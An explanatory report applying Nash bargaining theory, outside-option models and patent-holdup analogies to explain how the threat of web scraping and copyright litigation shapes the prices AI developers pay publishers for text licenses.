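# How bargaining power shapes data licensing between AI developers and publishers

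## What do AI developers license from publishers, and what can they take without a license?

AI developers, the companies that build AI models or products, need a great deal of text. Much of the best text belongs to publishers, which include newspaper groups, magazine houses, book publishers and other companies that own or control the rights to written work. A developer can either get a license, which is the owner's permission to use a work on agreed terms, usually for money, or scrape the text, which means using an automated program to copy it from the web without a license.

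AI developers license some text and take other text without a license. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), scraped web text is a particularly common source of material for building models. It made up 82% of the training mix, by weight, for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Some developers have also downloaded whole books from pirate libraries. A developer may license additional text because its competitors cannot get it or because the quality is reliable.

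### What publishers sell

Publishers have archives, live feeds and the right to display extracts to offer.

A developer licenses a publisher's archive, or back catalog, mainly to train models. To train a language model, engineers start with a network of billions of random numbers, run text through it, and adjust the numbers slightly each time so that the network gets better at predicting the text. The trained model uses these numbers and no longer needs the text. However, the numbers still preserve some passages word for word. The Copyright Office cites a study of one model that had memorized at least 1% of its training data, which contained more than 200 million documents.

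A live feed supplies current text for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches text when a user asks a question and bases its answer on what it finds. The Copyright Office gives the example of a user asking Anthropic's assistant Claude which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude writes a few search queries, a search engine runs them, and the system pulls the full text of the top articles, including ones from CBS and Billboard, for Claude to use in its answer. Alternatively, the developer copies articles into its own database beforehand, and the system searches there.

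The right to display extracts covers the publisher's words that a user sees, such as a headline, a quoted sentence or a snippet under a search result. Danish news publishers negotiate over this right together. They have interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford.

Training use and retrieval use differ in what a publisher can still withhold after a developer makes the first copy. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes data as nonrival, because one company's use leaves just as much for others, and as only partly excludable, because an owner can restrict access but copies are easy to make. A developer that has scraped an archive once can train future models on the same copy. The publisher can then withhold only new material and its permission.

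News is different because developers have to keep coming back for it. Tuesday's articles are no use to somebody who asks on Wednesday what happened overnight, and each visit gives the publisher another chance to block access or charge for it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas accordingly treat a corpus (a large, finished collection) and a stream (a continuous feed) as different units of sale, with buyers of a stream paying for the flow or for access to it. In practice, many contracts charge a yearly fee for limited-term access to an archive, although one would expect single payments for archives and recurring ones for feeds.

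Retrieval was already the faster-growing use in early 2025. TollBit helps websites charge AI bots for access. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* recounts TollBit's finding that visits by retrieval bots to its customers' sites overtook visits by training bots in the first quarter of that year. TollBit's customers are not a random sample of the web, but one would expect this shift as more people ask chatbots about current events.

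Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) disputes the distinction between training and retrieval. It argues that they are layers of a single product, since a system could not make sense of the articles it retrieves without a model that developers had already trained on publishers' text. On this view, paying only for retrieval treats the training text as free. That is a fair point about what publishers contributed, but it doesn't change what they can still refuse to supply, which probably matters more in a negotiation.

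### Crawlers, robots.txt and paywalls

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. It starts from a list of addresses, saves each page and follows the links to further pages. Search engines build their indexes this way. An organization named Common Crawl gives away copies of more than 250 billion pages collected over 17 years, so a developer doesn't need to run its own crawler.

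A site owner who wants to keep crawlers out can post a robots.txt file, a text file at the top level of the site. Each group of lines names a crawler, or all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site they may or may not visit. Martijn Koster devised the system in 1994, and he, Illyes and colleagues later made it a formal internet standard in *RFC 9309*. The standard describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and that "are not a form of access authorization". The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, as some AI companies' crawlers do, or one that gives a false name. Where a site has no robots.txt file, or no rule that fits, the crawler may fetch everything under the standard.

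Koster and colleagues tell site owners who want real control to use authentication, and paywalls normally work this way. The server checks that a visitor has a subscription before it sends the article, so a crawler without one gets only the headline and perhaps an opening paragraph. Some paywalls are weaker because the server sends the full text to every visitor and the page merely hides it. No paywall can protect copies already stored elsewhere, such as in a web archive. Paywalls also reduce the publisher's advertising revenue, because casual readers who would have seen the ads leave.

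### What copyright reserves to the owner

Although a crawler may enter a site unless the owner objects, copying a protected work requires the owner's permission or a legal exception. In the United States, section 106 of title 17 of the U.S. Code, *Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, gives the owner the exclusive rights to reproduce a work, prepare derivative works such as translations, distribute copies, and perform or display the work in public. The reproduction right matters most here. The Copyright Office points out that a developer repeatedly copies works while assembling training data, as it downloads files, moves them between machines and converts their formats. Retrieval also involves copying.

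AI developers don't need a license to use facts, because copyright protects only original expression. Anyone who reads in a newspaper that a minister has resigned may repeat it. This is of limited use to developers, because their software usually has to copy the whole article to extract the facts. Old works whose copyright has expired also need no license, but models trained on them do worse on modern language.

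For everything else, the main defense of an American developer is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission or payment. Under section 107, *Limitations on exclusive rights*, a court considers four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was
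- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value

Courts have no formula for combining the four factors. They decide each case on its own facts, and whoever used the work must prove that the use was fair. Opinions differ widely on whether training is fair use. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group for an open internet, thinks it generally is. The Copyright Office expects the answer to depend on which works the developer used, where it got them, what it used them for, and how well it controls the model's output. The Office thinks a developer goes beyond the established limits of fair use if it makes commercial use of vast amounts of protected work to produce competing content, especially if it got the work illegally. Courts are now considering the question.

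In the European Union, a 2019 directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work, including commercial developers, to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text to find patterns and other information. The exception does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right, which is known as opting out. For text on the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable. Developers can therefore mine a publisher's lawfully accessible work for free unless the publisher opts out, in which case the ordinary rule applies and the publisher can demand a license. The Copyright Office objects to this approach for the United States because it reverses the principle that a user must get consent, and because owners often do not control the sites on which their works appear.

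A developer that copies without a license or a valid defense owes damages. Section 504, *Remedies for infringement*, lets the owner claim its actual losses plus the profits that the infringer made from the work, but both are hard to calculate for one article among millions. If the owner registered the work in time, it can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The court picks an amount within a legal range of $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 for willful infringement, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing.

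The total therefore depends on the number of works. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a day, or 36,500 a year. At $750 each, the minimum comes to about $27.4 million. But the statute counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. If a court treated each daily issue as a compilation, the same year would contain 365 works and the minimum would drop to $273,750.

### Four ways to license

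The simplest license is a contract between one publisher and one developer. Brookings finds that such deals go to nationally or globally known publishers, which are also the most able to sue, and that local newspapers and other small outlets are effectively absent from the market. Cost must be part of the reason, since the legal fees for licensing a small archive could easily exceed what the text is worth to the buyer. Intermediaries such as TollBit reduce that cost by letting a site charge bots for each use.

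In collective licensing, many owners authorize one body, called a collective rights organization, to license their works together and divide the money among them. The organization commonly sells a blanket license, which covers every work in its catalog. Owners join by choice, and those who don't join can still refuse to license their works. RSL Collective, which launched in September 2025 to license web content to AI companies, offers a blanket license at a single price. When the Reuters Institute reported on it in 2026, it had about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian and the Associated Press, but its licensing plan was not yet active.

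By law, an extended collective license also covers owners of the same kind of work who never joined the organization that grants it. These owners can opt out and negotiate for themselves. The organization usually must first show that it represents a substantial number of owners, and it still negotiates the price with users. Some European countries use these licenses in other fields, such as copying for education.

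A compulsory license, or statutory license, lets anyone use a work in a particular way without the owner's consent, provided they pay a rate set by public authorities and meet the law's conditions. Congress created one for cable television systems, for example, because it thought it impractical for every system to negotiate with every owner whose broadcasts it carried.

### Asking first or paying afterwards

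Legal scholars use the terms "property rule" and "liability rule" to distinguish a license that an owner can refuse from one that it cannot. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) applies these rules to entitlements, which are interests that the law favors over conflicting ones. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price that the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, an outsider may take the entitlement and pay a value that a government body determines, even if the holder would have asked for more. For example, a private buyer has to persuade a homeowner to sell, whereas a government that takes the house by eminent domain only has to pay compensation.

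One-to-one contracts and voluntary collective licenses rest on a property rule, under which the owner can refuse permission. A compulsory license is a liability rule, under which a developer can use the work without permission but must pay for it. Under an extended collective license, owners can still refuse, but they must opt out to do so. Fair use fits neither rule, because the owner has no right to stop a fair use and receives nothing for it.

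On paper, a property rule protects an American publisher wherever fair use does not apply, so a developer needs permission to copy its archive. But if a developer scrapes the archive without asking, and the publisher sues and wins only money, the outcome is much like that of a liability rule, with a court setting the price years later. The developer pays the publisher nothing if the publisher never sues, or sues and loses. Only a court order to stop using the text would restore the publisher's veto.

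The Copyright Office suspects that the unsettled law of fair use distorts the licensing market in both directions. Some developers may buy licenses to escape the uncertainty, while others may not bother because they count on fair use. Even when developers can scrape a work for free, they might pay well for a license, because a scraped copy may be out of date, cut short by a paywall or the subject of a lawsuit. It is therefore unclear whether the ability to scrape lowers the price of a license.

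## How does Nash's theory of bargaining predict a price?

To tell whether scraping lowers the price of a license, we first need to know how the two sides would agree on a price without it. In the wheat market, competition largely sets the price, because a farmer who asks too much loses the customer to another farmer. But a newspaper's archive has one owner, and few companies would pay much for it. Economists call the extreme case, with one seller and one buyer, bilateral monopoly.

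Suppose a license would be worth $100,000 to a developer and would cost the publisher $10,000 in lost readers. Any price between $10,000 and $100,000 leaves both better off than no deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recall in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that economists long thought the choice within such a range depended on "bargaining ability", which doesn't explain much. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) showed that a few assumptions about what reasonable people would agree to are enough to single out one price, which is $55,000 in this example.

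### Nash's four assumptions

Nash described a negotiation by the agreements the parties could reach and by the disagreement point, which is what each side gets until they make a deal, or if they never do. He measured both in utility, a number for how much somebody wants an outcome. The numbers come from choices between gambles. Suppose getting nothing has zero utility. If a person likes a pen exactly as much as a coin toss between a hat and nothing, the pen has half the utility of the hat. As with temperature, the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Each possible agreement is a point on a graph, with one party's utility on each axis.

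Nash's solution rests on four assumptions, or axioms:

- The parties do not settle on an agreement if another one would make both better off (efficiency).
- If the graph looks the same from both sides, the parties gain equally (symmetry).
- Measuring one party's utility in different units does not change the agreement (scale invariance).
- If the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they would also choose it from a smaller set that still contains it (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

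The symmetry axiom treats the two parties as equally skilled at bargaining. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most debatable of the four axioms. It implies that parties who would settle on 55 with no limit on price would still settle on 55 if prices above 80 were banned, even though the ban removes the publisher's best outcomes but not the developer's. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) uses a different set of axioms, which lead to a solution where each party's gain is proportional to the largest gain it could have made.

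The only rule that satisfies all four of Nash's axioms is that the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. A party's gain is its utility from the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point.

The proof starts by setting both disagreement utilities to zero and choosing units so that the agreement with the largest product of utilities is the point (1, 1). No possible agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that usually gave (1, 1) and occasionally gave that agreement would have expected utilities whose product exceeded 1. The set of possible agreements therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where utilities add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require the parties to choose (1, 1). Independence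 of irrelevant alternatives implies that they still choose it when only the original set is available, and the result carries over to the original units by scale invariance.

Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, but the product would fall to 56.

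### From the assumptions to a price

Nash pointed out that money can often stand in for utility, as long as an extra dollar is worth about the same to a party throughout the range in question. The price then only moves money from one side to the other, so the two sides' gains add up to the same total at any price. This total, called the gains from agreement, is their combined payoff with a deal minus their combined payoff at the disagreement point. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the parties split the gains from agreement in half.

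In the example, each side gets 0 without a deal. At a price p, the developer gains 100 − p and the publisher gains p − 10, for a total of 90. Splitting this equally gives each side 45, so the price is 55. At that price, the product of the gains is 45 × 45 = 2,025, compared with 60 × 30 = 1,800 at a price of 40.

If one drops the symmetry axiom, the shares can be unequal. The bargaining weight, β, is the publisher's share of the gains from agreement, and the developer's share is 1 − β. Each side gets its disagreement payoff plus its share of the gains. Writing V for the value of the license to the developer, c for its cost to the publisher, and d with a subscript for each side's disagreement payoff, the price is:

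price = c + d<sub>publisher</sub> + β × (V − c − d<sub>publisher</sub> − d<sub>developer</sub>)

With equal weights, an extra dollar in the developer's disagreement payoff lowers the price by 50 cents, and an extra dollar in the publisher's raises it by the same amount. If the developer could earn 20 without a license, from a weaker product built on text whose copyright has expired, the gains from agreement would fall from 90 to 70. The price would fall from 55 to 45, even if the developer never sold the weaker product.

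Attitudes to risk also affect the price. Suppose a small newspaper needs the fee to survive, so the first dollars matter to it far more than the last. If its utility is the square root of its gain, while the developer's utility still equals its gain in dollars, the product of their utilities is largest when the newspaper gains 30 and the developer 60. The price falls to 40 because the newspaper has more to fear from ending up with nothing.

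### Choosing a threat beforehand

Nash's first paper dealt only with cases in which neither party can affect the other without its consent. That excludes much real bargaining, including any in which the developer can scrape the publisher's content. Nash extended the theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. Both parties then state their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both carry out their threats.

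The demand stage alone has too many solutions. If the publisher is certain to demand 80 of the 90, the developer's best response is to demand 10, and the same reasoning supports any other split. Nash solved this by making the parties slightly unsure of what is feasible. A higher demand then risks ending with no deal, which matters more to the party with more to lose. As the uncertainty shrinks toward zero, the demands approach the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains.

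In a sale for money with equal weights, each side's payoff depends on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. A party may therefore want to threaten an action that would hurt itself, if the action would hurt the other side more. If the publisher threatens a publicity campaign that would cost it 5 and the developer 15, the price rises from 55 to 60. The publisher doesn't run the campaign, because the parties reach a deal.

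But the threat raises the price only if the publisher is bound to carry it out. If the talks failed, dropping the campaign would save the publisher 5, and a developer that knows this has no reason to pay more. A threat is credible if, when no deal is made, the party that made it would be better off carrying it out than dropping it. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues share the doubts of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, about how often bargainers can commit themselves, but threats matter a great deal when they can.

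### Offers, counteroffers and impatience

Nash's axioms describe the agreement but not the talks that lead to it. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modeled the talks as a series of alternating offers. One side proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer after a delay. The offers can continue forever, but both sides would rather have money sooner. Rubinstein allowed only credible threats and found that, under fairly general conditions, the model has a single solution, in which the other side accepts the first offer.

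Suppose that each round of delay makes a deal worth 10% less to both sides. Whoever proposes must offer the other side as much as it could get by refusing and making its own proposal next round. If a proposer's share is x, waiting a round to propose is worth 0.9x, so the other side's share, 1 − x, must equal 0.9x. The proposer therefore gets 1/1.9 of the gains, or about 53%. In the licensing example, the price is about 57.4 if the publisher makes the first offer and 52.6 if the developer does. As the delay between offers gets shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and both prices approach 55.

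The more impatient side gets less. With very short delays, the publisher's share is the developer's discount rate (the rate at which it marks down money for each year of waiting) divided by the sum of both discount rates. If the publisher discounts at 20% a year and the developer at 10%, the publisher's share is one third and the price is 40. A newspaper short of cash might well be the more impatient side, though a developer in a hurry to launch a product could be instead.

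Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this model to Nash's solution. They compared two reasons to settle. The parties may dislike waiting, or they may fear that something, such as a change of management, will cut the talks short. In both versions the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but the disagreement point differs. If the parties settle because they dislike waiting, the disagreement point is what they get during a stalemate, such as what workers and a firm get while a strike lasts, and their impatience sets the bargaining weights. If they settle because they fear a breakdown, the disagreement point is what they would have afterwards, and the weights are equal.

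### Outside options

An outside option is what a side gets by breaking off the talks for good and doing something else. Using it as the disagreement payoff is a mistake in the alternating-offers model, though many economists have done so.

An outside option changes the price only if it would give a party more than the party would get anyway. Suppose that the developer could license a rival's archive instead, for a profit of 30 after paying the rival. It gets 45 in the baseline deal, so the publisher knows it would not leave, and the price stays at 55. If the rival's archive would bring a profit of 60, the developer would leave unless the publisher let it have at least 60. The publisher has no reason to concede more than that, so the price falls to 40.

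The table, which uses equal weights, compares this with an alternative that the developer can benefit from during the talks, such as income from a weaker product.

| Value of the alternative to the developer | Price if the developer has it during the talks | Price if the developer must end the talks to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 55 |
| 30 | 40 | 55 |
| 60 | 25 | 40 |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested this in the laboratory with a game of alternating offers in which players could leave for an outside option. They compared the results with two predictions. Under "split the difference", the conventional method, each player receives the value of any outside option and the two share the rest equally. Under "deal me out", they share the whole sum about equally unless one player's outside option is worth more than that share, in which case that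 player gets the value of the option. If the developer has an outside option of 30, split-the-difference gives a price of 40 and deal-me-out gives 55. Deal-me-out predicted the players' agreements well compared with the conventional method.

A much larger test comes from the Austrian labor market. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) studied four reforms that raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not for others. Workers have to leave their jobs to collect these benefits, so the benefits are an outside option. A standard model that uses unemployment as the disagreement point predicts that wages rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefits. The actual rise was less than one cent. Jäger and colleagues consider the alternating-offers model one promising explanation, though the result also fits models in which workers use offers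 from other employers to bargain.

Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, derive a similar distinction from axioms alone. In their solution, the parties subtract disagreement payoffs before they divide the rest, whereas a threat to leave only rules out agreements that are worse than leaving. The axioms do not determine which of a party's alternatives set its disagreement payoff and which count only as threats to leave. The order of moves can also matter. The outside option principle assumes that a party hears a last offer before it leaves. Binmore and colleagues report in their survey that if a party can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as it can when bargaining by telephone, several outcomes are possible, and the threat to leave works in some of them.

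### Where the theory may fail

In the models so far, each side knows what the deal is worth to the other. In practice, a publisher can only guess how much its archive would improve a developer's product. If it guesses too high, it may hold out for a price the developer will never pay, and economists often explain failed negotiations this way.

Efficient agreement is also less certain than the axioms imply. If delay costs both sides the same fixed sum per round, Rubinstein's model has many solutions, some of which involve delay. Vincent Crawford found in 1982 that talks can collapse when both sides commit themselves to tough demands without knowing how hard it will be to back down.

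The theory also works best with two parties. Avner Shaked constructed an example in which three players take turns proposing a split that all three must accept. Unless the players are very impatient, any division can be a solution. A developer that needs licenses from many publishers is therefore in a more complicated position than a two-party example suggests.

People also respond less to disagreement payoffs than Nash's solution predicts. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), Anbarci and Feltovich had pairs of students divide £10. The students earned their disagreement payoffs beforehand by turning letters into numbers. Nash's solution, like Kalai and Smorodinsky's, implies that each extra pound of a person's disagreement payoff raises their share of the agreement by 50 pence. In an earlier experiment by the same economists, in which people exchanged offers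 freely, it raised their share by only about 30 pence. The students in the 2017 experiment came close to the prediction only when they could exchange offers freely and one of them had a disagreement payoff of more than £5, so that an equal split would have given that student less than disagreeing.

In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) gave pairs of participants in Paris and Tokyo five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. Across 12 situations, the most common agreement gave both people equal earnings, and Nash's solution predicted poorly. The scale invariance axiom failed most clearly, because participants who could see each other's earnings wanted them to be equal. Some accepted equal earnings when they would have made more by refusing. On average, deal-me-out predicted best, so disagreement payoffs,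 much like outside options, mattered little until they exceeded an equal share.

The participants were mostly students playing for small sums against strangers, and a company with lawyers and a board would probably use more of its bargaining power. A publisher also can't easily insist on equal profits when it doesn't know the developer's profit.

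## When does the threat of scraping lower the price?

In the licensing example so far, a developer that failed to reach a deal went without the publisher's text, and the price was 55. Many developers could instead scrape the text and see whether the publisher sues. That option lowers the price when the publisher can't expect much from a lawsuit, but it can raise the price if the damages are likely to be large.

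The formula below was derived for this report. Its structure resembles that of the formula in *Injunctions, Hold-Up, and Patent Royalties* (Shapiro 2006) for a company that may be infringing a patent.

### A price formula that includes scraping

Suppose that if the parties make no deal, the developer scrapes the text and the publisher sues. The price then depends on V, the value of the license to the developer, on the publisher's bargaining weight β, and on the following:

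- s, the fraction of V that the developer gets from scraped text, which may be incomplete or out of date
- qD, the expected damages, or the probability q that the publisher wins multiplied by the amount D that it would receive
- k<sub>D</sub> and k<sub>P</sub>, what going to court costs the developer and the publisher
- h<sub>s</sub>, the harm that unlicensed use does to the publisher, for example in lost readers
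- h<sub>L</sub>, the harm that licensed use does to the publisher (the cost written c in the earlier formula)

Without a deal, the developer gets sV − qD − k<sub>D</sub> and the publisher gets qD − k<sub>P</sub> − h<sub>s</sub>. With a deal at price p, they get V − p and p − h<sub>L</sub>. Damages only move money from one side to the other, so they drop out of the total, and the gains from agreement are:

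(1 − s)V + k<sub>D</sub> + k<sub>P</sub> + h<sub>s</sub> − h<sub>L</sub>

In other words, a license supplies the value that scraping can't, saves both sides the cost of going to court, and may reduce the harm to the publisher, for instance by requiring links to its site. The publisher gets its disagreement payoff plus its share of these gains, so the price is:

p = qD − k<sub>P</sub> − h<sub>s</sub> + h<sub>L</sub> + β[(1 − s)V + k<sub>D</sub> + k<sub>P</sub> + h<sub>s</sub> − h<sub>L</sub>]

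This example uses the same developer and publisher as before, with V = 100, h<sub>L</sub> = 10 and equal bargaining weights. Amounts are in thousands of dollars. Suppose that scraped text is 80% as valuable as licensed text, that unlicensed use does the same harm as licensed use, and that a lawsuit would cost each side 5. The publisher has a 40% chance of winning 50, so expected damages are 20.

| | Developer | Publisher | Total |
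|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 80 − 20 − 5 = 55 | 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 | 60 |
| Deal at a price of 30 | 100 − 30 = 70 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 90 |

Each side gains 15 from the deal. The price is 30, compared with 55 when the developer couldn't scrape. The publisher's profit, after accounting for lost readers, falls from 45 to 20.

Expected damages raise the price dollar for dollar because they raise the publisher's disagreement payoff and lower the developer's. Court costs matter less, and here they cancel out because the two sides have equal costs and equal bargaining weights. If the developer's lawyers could raise the publisher's costs from 5 to 15, the price would fall from 30 to 25.

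Greater harm to the publisher can also lower the price. If a chatbot built on scraped articles took so many readers that h<sub>s</sub> rose from 10 to 30, the price would fall to 20, because the publisher would lose more without a deal. This is Nash's point about threats that hurt the other side. But a court may award more when the harm is greater, and harm to the market counts against a fair use defense. If each extra dollar of harm adds more than 50 cents to expected damages, the price rises instead.

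### When scraping lowers the price

Without scraping, the price is h<sub>L</sub> + β(V − h<sub>L</sub>). Comparing the two formulas shows that scraping lowers the price exactly when:

βsV + (1 − β)(k<sub>P</sub> + h<sub>s</sub>) > qD + βk<sub>D</sub>

The left side is how much scraping weakens the publisher's position, because the developer can get most of the text's value without a license and the publisher faces court costs and lost readers if the talks fail. The right side is how much the prospect of a lawsuit restores that position. In the example, the left side is 47.5 and the right side 22.5.

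When expected damages reach 45, the two sides are equal and the price is 55, the same as if scraping were impossible. When expected damages are 60, the price is 70. Without a deal, the publisher would then make 45 after court costs and lost readers, as much as it would make from a deal at 55. It therefore has no reason to accept 55, and the developer will pay more to avoid a lawsuit it expects to lose.

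The threat of scraping lowers the price more for a publisher with more bargaining power. With expected damages of 20, the threat cuts the price from 82 to 39 when β = 0.8, but only from 37 to 24 when β = 0.3. This is because the right to refuse is worth more to a publisher that can use it to get a high price, while a court would award both publishers the same damages.

Weak bargaining power can lower the price even without scraping, so a low price does not prove that scraping is to blame. In this example, a publisher with weak bargaining power that developers cannot scrape gets 37, which is less than the 39 that a publisher with strong bargaining power gets when developers can scrape it. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In its model, even if strict copyright forces every developer to buy a license, a developer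 with monopsony power (the power of a large buyer to push the price below its competitive level) pays creators too little for them to put in the socially best amount of effort.

### Would the publisher sue, and would the developer scrape?

The formula assumes that both sides' threats are credible, so one has to check what each side would do after the talks failed.

The publisher would sue if expected damages exceeded its court costs, which are 5 in the example. The harm from scraping doesn't affect this decision, because the publisher suffers it whether or not it sues. Shapiro assumes that his patent holder passes the equivalent test, but many publishers might not. Burns, Watson and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI, press and licensing*, a report from the media research firm Enders Analysis, that not every publisher can threaten to sue. They add that even the New York Times could have to pay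 its opponents' legal costs as well as its own if it lost its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. A newspaper that could not survive losing the 5 in court costs may have to forgo a lawsuit even if it would return 20 on average.

If the publisher cannot afford to sue, then qD, k<sub>D</sub> and k<sub>P</sub> are all zero. Without a deal, the developer gets 80 and the publisher loses 10. The gains from agreement are 20, and the price is 10. That price just covers the publisher's loss of readers, so the publisher makes no profit from the license. It still signs because without a deal it would lose the same readers and receive nothing.

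The developer would scrape if the value of the scraped text exceeded its expected damages and court costs. In the example, once expected damages reach 75, the developer would rather go without the text. Neither side then gets anything until they make a deal, and the price returns to 55. Just below 75, the price is almost 85, so the stronger legal claim brings the publisher about 30 less. Shapiro finds a similar drop in patent royalties at the point where a company would redesign its product rather than litigate.

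When expected damages are between 45 and 75, the developer would pay less if it could convince the publisher that it would never scrape. At expected damages of 60, promising not to scrape would save the developer 15. The promise would have to be binding, because the developer could still expect a profit of 15 from scraping if the talks failed.

A public policy of letting publishers opt out might serve as such a promise, if breaking it would be embarrassing enough. According to Burns and colleagues, OpenAI said it had begun to let publishers opt out of scraping for new models "because it's the right thing to do". A developer that expected to lose heavily in court would also have a selfish reason to let them opt out.

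### Scraping during the talks or after them

In the example so far, the developer can scrape while the talks continue. If it had to end the talks for good before scraping, scraping would be an outside option. It would then affect the price only if it was worth more to the developer than the 45 it gets from a deal at 55. With expected damages of 20, scraping is worth 55 to the developer, so the publisher has to leave it at least that much, and the price is 45 instead of 30.

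| Expected damages | Price if the developer can scrape during the talks | Price if it must end the talks to scrape |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the publisher cannot sue | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 30 | 45 |
| 30 | 40 | 55 |
| 45 | 55 | 55 |
| 60 | 70 | 55 |
| 75 or more | 55 | 55 |

As an outside option, scraping never raises the price, because a developer with poor prospects in court simply stays at the table.

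The first treatment fits most negotiations better, because a developer can run a crawler without leaving the talks. Padilla and Prasad make this point about intellectual property in general in *Demystifying licensing debates*. Unless a court enforces the owner's rights, the user can already use the property while it negotiates, so it has little reason to offer a good price. Both authors are consultants whose clients have an interest in the question, but the observation seems right.

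A lawsuit doesn't have to end the talks either, just as a union and a firm can keep bargaining during a strike. The New York Times sued after its negotiations stalled, and Burns and colleagues thought the high stakes made the case more likely to end in a licensing deal. Binmore and colleagues compared two motives for settling, impatience and fear that the talks will break down. The difference matters little here because the developer would scrape during a stalemate and continue after a breakdown, so its disagreement payoff is much the same in both cases.

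Training is a partial exception, because using scraped text for a particular model is rather like walking away from negotiations. A developer has to choose its text before it trains a model, so if it uses a scraped copy, a license signed six months later comes too late to improve that model. The two sides can still negotiate over the next one.

Retrieval has no such deadline, because the developer needs new articles every day. During a stalemate, the developer's daily payoff is the value of the articles it scrapes that day minus the damages it expects to owe for them.

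The laboratory evidence is mixed. The developer's disagreement payoff of 55 is more than half of the 90 at stake. In such a case, Anbarci and Feltovich's results suggest a price of 30, while Navarro and Veszteg's suggest 45. The safest prediction is probably a price between the two.

### Patents that may be invalid

Patent licensing raises a similar problem, which economists have studied for longer. *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (Lemley and Shapiro, 2007) considers a company whose product contains a feature that someone else claims to have patented. Nobody can be sure whether the patent is valid or whether the product infringes it until a court decides.

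Suppose the feature adds $1 to the value of each unit and the two sides bargain equally well. The royalty for a patent that is certain to be valid would then be 50 cents. If the patent holder has a 40% chance of winning, Lemley and Shapiro's benchmark is 40% of 50 cents, or 20 cents. In general, their benchmark is the probability of winning, times the patent holder's bargaining share, times the value of the feature.

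The scraping formula gives the same kind of discount if a court would set damages at the price the parties would have agreed on without scraping, and if scraped text is as good as licensed text. Suppose that price is 55 and the publisher again has a 40% chance of winning. Expected damages are then 22, and so is the price of the license, which is 40% of 55. If scraped text is only 80% as good, the price is 32, because the publisher also gets half of the extra 20 that the license is worth. Patent disputes are usually like the first case, because the infringing company already has the whole feature and the patent holder has nothing more to supply.

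Lemley and Shapiro mainly worry that royalties will exceed the benchmark, because a patent holder that wins may get an injunction, a court order that takes the whole product off the market. Suppose the company makes $10 on each unit, would lose 10% of its sales while it redesigned the product, and would spend 20% of the feature's total value on the redesign. The royalty would more than double, from 20 to 42 cents, although the feature is still worth only $1. In 2006 the maker of the BlackBerry paid a patent company $612.5 million when its email service faced a possible shutdown. Shapiro notes that many observers attributed the sum to this threat rather than to the value of the technology.

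A court order against an AI developer could work in the same way. Suppose that winning would also entitle the publisher to an order barring the developer from using its text, and that complying would cost the developer 50 in retraining and lost sales. The publisher could charge half of that, or 25, to lift the order. Since it has a 40% chance of winning, the price would rise by 10, from 30 to 40. Withdrawing a model could also cost far more than any one archive is worth. If it cost $10 million, even a 1% chance of such an order would add $50,000 to the price of this $100,000 license.

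Doubts about a patent do not always reduce the royalty. If the company would design its product to avoid the patent without a license, it would lose the feature even if the patent was invalid. Lemley and Shapiro show that it then pays the full 50 cents. Likewise, a developer that would never scrape pays 55 for a license that a developer willing to scrape could get for 30, even if the publisher's legal claim is doubtful. A large company with a reputation to protect would therefore probably pay more than a start-up with little to lose, even if both had the same amount of money.

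Elhauge (2008) disputes Lemley and Shapiro's conclusions in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties?*, arguing that the royalties predicted by such models are often below the best rate. Their disagreement is mainly about how much inventors should receive, and threats could affect the price in the same way whoever is right. Kieff and Layne-Farrar (2012) distinguish patent holdup from reverse patent holdup, in which the user has more bargaining power. Scraping looks more like reverse holdup when the publisher can't afford to sue, and more like holdup when a court might order the developer to withdraw a finished model.

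### Why the parties may fail to agree

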